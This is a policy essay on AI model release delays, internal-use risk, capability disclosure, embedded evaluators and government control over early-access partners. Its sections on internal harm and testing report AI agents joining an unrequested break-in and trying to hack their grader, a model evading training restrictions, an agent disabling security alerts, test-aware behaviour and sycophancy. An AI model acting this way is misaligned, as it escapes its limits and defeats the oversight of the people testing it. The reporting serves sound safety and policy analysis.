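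Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become better at persisting with difficult tasks, but persistence can also lead a model to continue when it should stop and ask. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes a choice between persisting and asking. A test that measured only how many tasks the model finished could have made this change look like a simple improvement.

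OpenAI had commercial reasons to go ahead. Its annual developer conference was the next day, and Anthropic launched a competing model on the day of the announcement. A legal deadline in October would have added to that pressure and might have forced OpenAI to release a model it considered deceptive. A law could exempt unsafe models, but a company that decided for itself which models were unsafe could use the exemption to withhold any model it chose.

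The case is good evidence that companies need the freedom to withhold a model, but it doesn't show that they always use that freedom well. OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, which the UK AI Security Institute found more likely than two older OpenAI models to carry out unauthorised attacks in simulations. The press reports on GPT-6.1 Astra don't include failure rates, so outsiders can't tell how far the model fell below OpenAI's standard or whether another company would have released it.

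Anthropic is also using this freedom to hold back some newer models until its filters against misuse improve, according to Tech Trenches. Under a deadline, it would have to sell those models with filters it considers too weak.

### Harm before release

Testing before release may come too late, because a model can do harm while it is still inside the company. In July 2026, during one of OpenAI's own tests, hundreds of AI agents took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), they also tried to hack the system that graded their performance. Nobody was hurt, and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, just as badly aligned, could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

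More weeks of testing before release would not have prevented the attack. Marius Hobbhahn, the head of Apollo Research, concluded that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm". He argues that a capable misaligned model will cause harm earlier, during training or internal tests. Some evaluators therefore want outside testing during training, which embedded evaluators could do.

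A second incident supports Hobbhahn's view. On 20 September, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to work offline got around its restrictions during training and contacted a public chatbot. Mint reports that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about another two and a half hours. OpenAI then stopped training and testing its most powerful models until it had better precautions. The model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so shelving that release did not address this danger.

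Companies can be much more cautious about release than about internal use. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic held Mythos back for four months for safety. The company's staff had been using an early version since February, after a 24-hour review. The delay protected the public from misuse by outsiders, but if the model had been prone to sabotage, that review would have been the main check before staff began using it.

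A delay before training deals with this danger more directly. According to The Straits Times, Anthropic says that postponing its next training run helped it find and fix over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company hasn't said how many were serious, but some fixes could limit what a disobedient model can reach.

Testing before release is still necessary. A filter that stops strangers from getting help with a pathogen is hardly needed until strangers can use the model. The incidents show that companies should do some of their testing earlier, before a model gets wide access to their systems, and that even the tests need strong containment, but they are not evidence that an earlier release would make anyone safer.

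### Faults that testers miss

Another reply is that some faults appear only when many people use a model. OpenAI acknowledges that nobody can test a model in every situation where it might be used, so tests have to approximate real use, and they sometimes do so poorly.

A study by OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen used anonymised records from the company's programming tool Codex to compare how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar real work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports that all six respected them less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points. One might have expected the opposite, since a model may behave better when it detects a test.

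The models mentioned being tested in their written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones. But they often misjudged what the test was for. When they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, they succeeded 61.3% of the time. When they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions, they succeeded 22.8% of the time, perhaps because they took the warning for a trick.

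Hsu and Arnesen caution that their test cases only approximately matched real ones, and six models are a small sample. The test was still useful for comparing models, since those that scored better tended to do better in real use. But it made every model look less safe than it was. Another test could err in the opposite direction, and the company would not know which way its test erred until it had seen the model in real use.

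Flattery in GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, is probably the best-known fault that a company found only after release. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update within days because it agreed with users far too readily. The company later explained that the update had done well in tests and in a trial with a small share of users, but that it had no test specifically for flattery. OpenAI had released the update even though some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. Wide use revealed how serious the problem was, but the company could have caught it earlier by listening to its testers.

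A model can be widely used inside a company before it is released to the public. OpenAI has described an internal agent that switched off security alerts because they were sent through Slack, an office chat program, and a user had told it not to send messages there. Thousands of employees doing ordinary work will produce many such misunderstandings. But their use is less likely to reveal how a model responds to a lonely teenager or a fraudster, or how it behaves in a language that few of them speak.

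Even a year of testing before release could miss some of a model's abilities and some weaknesses in its safeguards, because the tools needed to find them do not exist yet. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* recommends testing a model again when other people build new software around it or find new ways past its safeguards.

Public use is a useful addition to testing but a poor replacement for it. When OpenAI released a chatbot that flattered its users, it could withdraw the model and repair most of the damage. But if the first sign of a fault is an attack on a hospital or a working recipe for a pathogen, the company learns about it too late.

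### A deadline and a bar on internal use

These objections count heavily against a law that sets a deadline for release. They count less against Patel's proposed rule, which lets a company take as long as it likes to release a model but bars it from using the model to build a successor until the public has had it for 90 days.

If a company needs 12 weeks after training to test a model and fix its faults, a law requiring release within eight weeks would cut off the last four. The company would also have little reason to look hard for faults near the deadline, since it would have to release the model whatever it found.

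Under Patel's rule, the company could spend all 12 weeks testing, but its researchers would then have to wait about 13 more weeks, until about 25 weeks after training, before using the model to build a successor. Any fault that delayed release would also delay that research, so the company would gain by starting its tests during training, hiring more testers and giving outsiders better access. If it finished the same tests in eight weeks, its researchers could start using the model about 21 weeks after training.

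The company could gain the same four weeks by skipping a third of the tests. Today, longer testing delays sales but not necessarily research, because staff can use the model during testing. Even so, many testers get only a week or two. Patel's rule would add pressure from the company's own researchers to finish sooner, so it would encourage thorough testing only if the company also faced consequences for skipping tests.

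A law could discourage companies from cutting tests short by restarting the 90-day wait whenever a company had to withdraw a model because of a serious fault. If the repairs and the new wait took 20 weeks, skipping four weeks of tests would save time on average only if it raised the chance of a withdrawal by less than 20 percentage points (4 ÷ 20). That would deter the most reckless launches, but a company could still save time on average by skipping the tests, even if this added a 10% chance of a serious fault. To prevent this, somebody other than the company would have to decide when the tests were complete. The law would also need a rule for withdrawals made for other reasons, such as the government order that took Fable 5 offline in June 2026.

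GPT-6.1 Astra shows that such a law would need to define carefully what counts as building a successor. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures* reports that OpenAI planned to keep the underlying model and train it further for later versions of GPT-6. Patel's rule would let OpenAI shelve the model indefinitely, but if further training counted as building a successor, OpenAI could not turn the shelved model into a safer one. The law should allow that training while still barring the faulty model from doing the research itself.

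## Disclosing capabilities instead of sharing access

A company that isn't ready to release a model can still disclose what the model can do. Test results don't let anyone use the model, so disclosure avoids most of the misuse risk of wider access. It also doesn't set a launch date, so testers don't lose time. How well it guards against concentrated power depends on who gets the information and what they can do with it.

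### What to tell whom

Useful disclosures would include test results, the amount of AI research that internal models do, incidents, and safeguards. Companies can safely publish most of this in outline. People can learn of a danger from a model's hacking score without learning how to hack. A company can describe an incident after fixing the weakness behind it, and can report how often testers got past a filter without printing the wording that worked.

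Incidents may be the most useful thing to disclose, because they show what a model has actually done. In a November lawsuit against OpenAI, California's attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", ITPro reports. No court has tested that figure yet. If companies had to publish incidents promptly, outsiders could count them without a lawsuit.

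Some details should not be public. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic says that some of its safety work would help malicious people and some, such as information about computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that developers describe their security to the public in general terms and give the details to a designated agency on request.

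The same split would suit information about power inside a company. A regulator could ask how many people can use the company's best model, who is exempt from monitoring, and how much computing power goes to internal research. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, similarly recommends that developers report signs of insider threats mainly to regulators, in confidence.

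Embedded evaluators can look at the records behind a company's claims. If a company reports two cases of staff misuse in three months, a regulator may have to trust that number, while an evaluator with access to the logs can look for unreported cases. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, calls part of this work "confirmation", which means checking how a developer ran its own tests and whether the results support its conclusions.

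### What the law requires

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 calculations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, including risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of internal use every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

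A developer has to publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to outsiders. The state's public records law does not cover the summaries on internal use, so a model that never leaves the company may appear only in a document that the public can't request.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The European Union also has a code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with its AI Act. According to Maheshwari and colleagues, all three sets of rules require developers to plan for risks from internal use and to report on their safeguards and the remaining risks. They propose one report format that would satisfy all three. Companies would write a new report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model.

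That timing would be better than a quarterly schedule. Maheshwari and colleagues note that Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and a secret period that long can fall entirely between two quarterly summaries. Amodei's proposed law would require risk assessments before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If regulators received those assessments immediately, they would know about a model before its developer had gained much from it.

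A more basic gap is in how SB 53 defines a catastrophe. It must be a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does over $1 billion in damage, and it must be of a listed kind, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight, or a model's escape from control. The definition covers a developer's own use of a model, and Anthropic (2026) recommends something similar for federal law. But SB 53's definition would probably not cover an executive who used a secret model to plan an election campaign or outmanoeuvre a regulator. California also does not require companies to report how much power a secret model gives its owners.

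Companies may also treat the reports as paperwork. thezvi supports audited risk assessments but asks who would audit them, and doubts that anyone could write a requirement that a determined company couldn't game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for SB 53 separate from its own safety policy, and takes this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another "for real". This is weak evidence of bad faith, because two documents can honestly describe the same practices. But it does mean that a regulator should check what a company does as well as what it files.

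Anthropic has drafted a federal bill that would use outside evaluators for this, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*. Evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and have 72 hours after an assessment to report any imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill. The department could then ask a federal judge to suspend the model. Developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the findings. The bill would also override some state laws, including California's. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a competing House bill. The list of risks again leaves out misusing a model to gain political power.

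### The September pledges and the November agreements

Outsiders have most of their current access because companies agreed to give it. On 12 September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators access like an employee's. They would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training methods as well as its finished models. He compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar pledge the same day. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI later signed a White House accord that calls for independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

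Under terms Anthropic published in October, six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and the design of the models remain off limits. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions in narrow categories, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish.

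Excluding model design shows that disclosure can conflict with competition even when the recipient is trustworthy. Anthropic fears leaks because its evaluators may also work for other developers, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*. METR researchers who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. These precautions are reasonable, but a model's design can affect how dangerous it is.

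OpenAI announced its own agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Besides METR and Apollo Research, it chose Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. The terms below come from the announcements by OpenAI and the assessors, including Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

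| Assessor | What it examines | What it may see | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developer's control, and whether anyone would notice | Selected public and unreleased models, training data, monitoring records | Six people for four months; restricted conversations with staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by rewards) | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from that run | Narrower than the broad survey METR had proposed |
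| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | A handful of models, their raw reasoning, selected tests and safety documents | Six weeks; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Internal models and systems | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but says it does not meet Altman's pledge. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, the first job Amodei had given embedded evaluators. He also thinks Goodfire's role looks much like contract work, and mentions a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for over $5 billion.

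According to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Apollo Research can talk freely only with employees OpenAI has approved. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before the conversation becomes substantive. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told the station's partner NPR that employees help evaluators find their blind spots. She also objected that no assessor can read the company's internal chat. OpenAI replied that embedded evaluations have no agreed standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

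An employee who wants to warn an evaluator about the chief executive would hardly want to do so through the company. Having to arrange contact through the company therefore matters more for abuse of power than for faults in a model, which an evaluator can often find by testing.

Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers OpenAI had recently fired, says he asked colleagues why they were still negotiating over small improvements in access after Altman had publicly promised much more. Balesni may have a grievance, but Transluce also says its access is "not comparable" to an employee's.

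The assessors did obtain some useful rights, which will at least let readers know which questions went unanswered. Although Apollo Research can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Transluce will report which requests for access OpenAI declined.

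For people worried about secret models, the worst restriction is that Transluce can publish findings only on models the public already has, even though it will examine at least one that only OpenAI uses. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce describes that committee as independent, but the foundation controls OpenAI, so reporting to the committee is not the same as telling a regulator or the public.

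### Proofs from unreleased models

Companies also reveal what their secret models can do when they publish the models' work, such as the mathematical proofs from unreleased OpenAI and Anthropic models.

A proof is unusually good evidence of a model's capabilities because outsiders can check it without trusting the company or using the model. Mathematicians can check each step, and a computer can do so if somebody writes the proof in a formal language. Outsiders can't check a secret model's benchmark score this way. If a proof of a famous open problem holds up, the model or the people working with it did something nobody had managed before.

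A proof shows only the minimum a model can do. It doesn't show how much the model's users helped, how much computing power they used or how often the model failed. A model that proves 300 theorems in 400 attempts is far more reliable than one that needs 40,000 attempts to prove as many, yet the published papers could look the same.

Mathematics is also among the abilities that companies are most willing to show, because a difficult proof brings prestige and rarely helps a criminal. A company has much less reason to publish evidence that its model can manipulate voters or break into banks, so outsiders who judge secret models by their published work will mostly see harmless skills. Anthropic partly fills this gap for hacking by publishing digital fingerprints of undisclosed software flaws, but outsiders can't tell how serious a flaw is until the company reveals it.

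### Whether outsiders can rely on the measurements

A test score depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out what a model can do, such as giving it more time, better tools or several attempts. OpenAI writes in its guidance on outside evaluations that capability claims "are only as strong as the elicitation behind them". A standard set of tools makes comparisons between models fair, but it can understate a model's ability if it leaves out something the model needs. OpenAI says the choice of tools materially changed GPT-5.5's results on simulated cyberattacks.

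A company can truthfully report a low score by testing a model with poor tools. It might do this for a regulator and use better tools when it reports to investors. A disclosure rule should require companies to state the tools, number of attempts and amount of computing power behind each score, and to let an evaluator repeat some tests with a different set-up.

Evaluators also need to keep their tests secret, because a developer that sees the questions in advance can train its model to answer them. *Position* (2025), a paper on outside evaluation, calls this a problem of mutual privacy, since the developer wants to hide its model too. It explores cryptography and special hardware as possible solutions. Ideally, the evaluator could run a secret test on a secret model, and neither side would learn more than the result. This could make scores more trustworthy, but it wouldn't reveal who had been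 using the model or for what.

Rare misbehaviour is hard to find even in accurate records. Suppose a model tries to escape its restrictions in one of every 10,000 runs. An evaluator who reads 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts has about a 10% chance of seeing an attempt, and would need to read about 30,000 for a 95% chance. Good monitoring can pick out suspicious transcripts, but then the evaluator depends on the company's monitors.

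Evaluators ask AI agents to do much of the reading. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days at OpenAI, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). They reported that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement and reliability were significantly worse than a human researcher's. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, wrote that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Outsiders still learned a lot, but six days is a poor basis for concluding that nothing else went wrong.

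### What people can do with the information

Disclosure can warn people about a capability without giving them access to the model. According to Boise State Public Radio, a recent report on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up model development raised concerns in the field about how close the top companies are to recursive self-improvement. Legislators who know about a capability early can write rules before it spreads.

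A warning alone doesn't defend anyone. A water company that learns that a secret model can break into its control systems can disconnect some equipment and prepare for an outage, but it can't find the flaws the model would find. The developer could look for them and pass on the results, as OpenAI did with its Linux patches. This works well for public code but less well for private code, which many owners won't hand over. It also leaves the developer to choose whom to help first.

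Sharing the results is hardly possible for persuasion and political strategy. An opposition party that knows the government has a far better AI strategist still has to campaign without one. A business whose competitor owns the best model is in the same position. Disclosure can help them demand access or ask a court to intervene, but they still depend on someone else to act.

Asawa and Gonzalez, in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*, compare frontier AI with nuclear weapons. The weapons' details were secret, but scientists outside the programmes understood enough of the physics to warn the public and oppose government policy. Asawa and Gonzalez accept that AI is a very different technology, and think the situation is already worse in one respect, because fewer and fewer people outside the companies know how the best systems work. In their view, evaluations can't fix this while developers decide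 who gets access, what the evaluations cover and how much becomes public. They want permanent nonprofit institutions, backed by governments, industry and philanthropists, that do frontier research themselves and train both researchers and policymakers. Such institutions would be expensive and would need access to models as well as information about them.

Disclosure also achieves little if nobody can act on it. Representative Ted Lieu welcomed Anthropic's pledge on evaluators but said it would have limited effect if the company could not control its models, according to The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026). He asked Amodei to certify that Anthropic could turn its models off. In June, Amodei had called transparency laws and similar measures "not enough". Anthropic wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, which would let regulators act on what they learn.

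### Rivals and confidential reports

Publishing a score can also encourage rivals by showing them that a goal is achievable. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of an AI race, teams often take more risks when they can see each other's capabilities. Nobody has shown how large this effect is for real disclosures, and companies already advertise many of their best results. The danger is probably greatest when a company discloses an ability that its competitors thought was years away.

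Confidential reporting removes most of this danger. A regulator can learn that a model has crossed a threshold, inspect the safeguards and order a delay without telling competitors. Reports could leak, but regulators usually don't need the weights or training methods, and a leaked score would be much less useful to a rival than either of those.

When a company reports confidentially to a regulator, the public gets no warning and can't judge whether the regulator is doing its job. Officials might ignore a report because they are friendly with the company, or might ask for the model themselves. A president planning to abuse power could learn from the report which company had the most useful system. Sending the same report to a bipartisan legislative committee, or to more than one agency, would make it harder for one office to bury or exploit it.

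Companies could also publish less precise information sooner and the details later. A company might announce immediately that it is using a model substantially better at hacking than any public one, then publish the scores three months later. Rivals would learn that such a model exists but not how far ahead it is or how its developer built it. A hospital would know enough to install its patches faster.

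## Who decides which partners get early access

A company that shares a restricted model with selected partners keeps it away from most criminals. But it also decides which organisations can repair their systems before attackers catch up, and those it leaves out can't control that decision.

Suppose two companies sell patient-record software to hospitals, and one gets a restricted model in April while the other gets it in October. For six months, the first company can fix flaws in its software while the second doesn't know about its own, and the first company's sales staff can tell hospitals about this difference. The second company has good reason to stay on friendly terms with the model's developer, and so does the first, because it will want the next model too.

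Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) calls this control over access a new centre of power in cybersecurity. Security firms used to compete mainly on talent, data and infrastructure, but now also compete on access. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for Mythos Preview. The AI companies also profit, because choosing their customers lets them sell a capability too dangerous to sell to everyone.

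### How Anthropic chose its partners

Anthropic mainly chose organisations whose software many other people rely on. In April, it said its Glasswing partners' systems made up a very large share of what attackers around the world could target. It used a similar test in June, based on how many people a major attack could affect. Anthropic did not explain in either announcement how it chose among the many organisations that could pass such a test.

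The 11 launch partners besides Anthropic were all American. Only one was a bank, and two, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, sell security products and compete with many companies that Anthropic left out. Tech Jack Solutions, a technology site, pointed out in April that thousands of corporate security teams, government agencies and independent researchers had no access, and that Anthropic had published no criteria for joining. Open-source maintainers, however, could apply through an existing programme.

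The June expansion also reached other countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats a Financial Times list that includes Australia, France, Germany, India, Japan and South Korea. All the countries it names are friendly to the United States, and none is in Africa or Latin America. NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also reportedly got access, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026) reports that Anthropic declined to name the new participants. A public list would show thieves whose accounts to steal, but outsiders need one to check whether the partners fit the stated test.

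Choosing partners by the number of people an attack could affect favours big companies and big countries. A utility that supplied everyone in New Zealand would have only about five million customers. Large organisations also tend to have good security teams already, so the model may help them less. Suppose early access lowers the chance of a serious attack by 0.1 percentage points for a software company with 100 million users, and by 10 percentage points for a neglected water utility with 2 million customers. On average, giving the software company access would protect 100,000 people, and giving it to the utility would protect 200,000. Anthropic would do better to consider both each applicant's size and how much it needs the help, though need is harder to estimate.

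Anthropic kept the group small because it had no safeguards strong enough to let everyone use the model. In June it said it would next favour more infrastructure providers, maintainers of critical open-source software and safety testers, and that it intended to extend access much further abroad. It set up a separate programme for American state, local and tribal governments, with up to $15 million in credits for its AI services. Smaller governments can apply, and California and Texas have joined, according to StateScoop.

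### How Washington got involved

American agencies first approached Anthropic as potential users. In April, some of them asked the White House budget office whether they could use Mythos, according to Axios' *Trump officials negotiating access to Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026). By then, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute over military use of its models, and the two were in court.

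A government that wants to use a model has an interest in who else gets it. Claw Times, a little-known news site, reports that the White House opposed an expansion to about 120 organisations, partly because officials feared it would slow the government's use of Mythos. Anthropic denied being short of computing power. The report is weak evidence, and Anthropic's larger expansion in June followed several weeks of work with the government and others.

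President Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave the government a formal role in choosing partners. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered". A developer can then choose to give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government select together. The public may wait much longer than 30 days, because the partner stage comes after that period. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had pushed for 14.

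The order does not specify who decides if the government and the developer disagree about a partner. It says only that early access should promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure. Elsewhere it directs agencies to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get AI security tools, including covered models where appropriate. These organisations would do badly on Anthropic's test of size.

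The order does not authorise a compulsory licence for new models, but it leaves the government's other legal powers unchanged, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The directive of 12 June

Three days after Anthropic launched Fable 5, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic could comply only by switching off both models for all customers.

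In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern. It believed the government had heard of a way to get around Fable 5's safeguards by asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic said this method had turned up a few minor, known flaws, which other public models could also find. It argued that applying the same standard to the whole industry would stop nearly all new releases.

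This is Anthropic's account, and the government may have known more than it told the company. But their feud made the government's motives hard to judge. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Trump administration reignites its feud with Anthropic over latest AI models* (2026) reports that David Sacks, who had recently left his post as White House AI adviser, publicly accused Anthropic of releasing Fable 5 recklessly. A column in Business Standard considers whether the administration was coercing a company it disliked, but warns against assuming that security was only a pretext.

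The government let Mythos 5 return to a small group of defenders after about two weeks and later lifted the controls on Fable 5. According to the same column, approved users of Mythos 5 had to accept much stricter terms. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a law to set out a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

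### Twenty approved customers

The government treated OpenAI less harshly later that month, at least formally. *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the government individually approved each of the roughly 20 partners that first got the model. The Information reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff to expect approval "customer-by-customer" (summarised in Ubergizmo, 2026). OpenAI's public statement said only that it had shared the partners' participation with the government (quoted in Fortune, 2026).

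The Trump administration asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model because the model had "Mythos-like" capability, a source told Axios (*Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release*, 2026). Lutnick wanted all the relevant agencies to test and approve it first.

OpenAI objected that such a process keeps the best tools from businesses, defenders and foreign partners who need them. It complied because it thought this was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that the administration had lifted the restrictions by 8 July, 12 days after the preview began.

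A White House official denied that OpenAI had needed clearance, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted". OpenAI says it limited access to the model at the government's request, while the White House says that companies decide for themselves, so neither accepts responsibility for refusing a customer.

### The unpublished list

In July, CNBC reported that the Trump administration had begun to dictate which companies could use the newest models (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). The report relies on two anonymous sources, one of whom said that future partner programmes, such as Anthropic's Glasswing and OpenAI's Daybreak, would need explicit government approval for each partner. It also says that a new clearinghouse called Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approvals. Trump's order had described the clearinghouse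 only as a way to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches.

The White House again replied that companies decide. Quartz (2026) and Constantin (2026), in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, repeat CNBC's claim without independent sources, so they add little to the evidence. Later events show that the government influences who gets access, but they don't show that it approves every partner.

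The administration finished its framework for reviewing models on 1 August and showed it to leading companies a few days later, but did not plan to publish it. Fortune (2026) reports that the public did not know which models the framework covered, where the thresholds were or which trusted partners would get early access. According to The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist*, a place on the whitelist may be one of the most sought-after privileges in corporate America.

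More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview had largely left out smaller and open-source developers. A large company that has read the rules can design its model and time its launch to fit them, while a small one may not learn until it is ready to launch that it should have talked to the government months earlier.

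### Britain's access

Allied governments can lose access too. In September, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the UK AI Security Institute until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said the government wanted to secure American systems first because "they're American companies", according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*.

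Anthropic did not give the institute Mythos 5.1, which it offered only to American organisations. The company said it was coordinating with the US government to extend access at home and abroad, according to *ΗΠΑ*, a Greek report on the dispute from enikos.gr. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that the institute still got some of the world's best models before release, including GPT-6 Astra.

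Leaving out a capable tester can do more harm than leaving out a customer such as a bank. The bank loses the benefit of using the model, but without the tester, everyone may miss a fault that the tester would have found.

In October the US administration dropped its request, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters summarises in *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models, Telegraph says* (2026). The institute then tested Mythos 5.2 before its November release, which fits the report. Britain has the best-funded government institute of this kind, but it still lost and regained access within weeks without any published rule to appeal to, and a poorer country would have less to bargain with.

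Countries that Washington leaves out could use Chinese models. CNBC reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3 had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6 by mid-July. But the Business Standard column reports that Chinese officials have discussed restricting exports of their best models too. If both governments restricted exports, most countries would depend on one or the other for a frontier model.

### Why discretion could be dangerous

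An insider could gain power by controlling who else may use an unreleased model, as well as by using it themselves, which is the more familiar concern. For some months, the model may offer protection or a commercial advantage that people cannot get elsewhere. If the insider can refuse or withdraw access without explanation, anyone who needs it has a reason to please the insider, even if the insider never asks for anything.

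A newspaper that relies on a model to protect its sources might hesitate to investigate the company that supplies it. In the worst case, a government that planned to stay in power illegally could secure its own systems while keeping courts and opposition parties off the early-access list, leaving their systems exposed. Anyone planning a coup would also have a strong motive to pressure or infiltrate whoever controls the list.

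The power to choose early-access partners depends on how long nobody else offers a comparable model. For now, early access is valuable, but most organisations can manage without it because public models can already find many of the flaws that restricted ones find. Access would matter far more if the leading model were years ahead of the others.

Having more than one gatekeeper also helps. A company that Anthropic turns down can apply to OpenAI, unless the same government office has to approve both developers' partners. Letting the government choose would remove the developers' commercial bias, but a rejected company might then have nowhere else to apply. The government can also put more pressure on an applicant than an AI company can, because it already has prosecutors, regulators and an army.

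### The case for quick judgement

The main reply is that somebody has to act fast, and that a model's developers know best what it can do. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with partners six weeks after first using it internally. Axios reported that political infighting over how strict the government's programme should be delayed Trump's order by weeks. If Anthropic had needed to wait for a law, defenders might have lost much of their head start.

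A fixed rule can also target the wrong danger. A rule about hacking would be little use for a model whose unexpected strength was political persuasion. Siméon Campos, an AI start-up founder, warned in Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) that companies might game the benchmarks that decide which models a regulation covers.

These are good reasons to let a developer pick its first few partners without a long procedure. They are much weaker once a programme has run for months and has 200 members, because by then the developer has had time to write down how it chooses. A developer that knows its model well may also know little about water systems or hospitals, so it can easily misjudge who needs protection most. Quick decisions can also be poor ones. If Anthropic's account of the June directive is correct, the government acted fast on thin evidence.

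Businesses also need some predictability. Mark Pincus, an investor in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target". *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes AI companies' access decisions as ad hoc and calls for shared benchmarks and more accountable processes.

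As a compromise, a developer could pick its initial partners freely for, say, 60 days. After that, every partner, old or new, would have to qualify under published rules.

### Possible remedies

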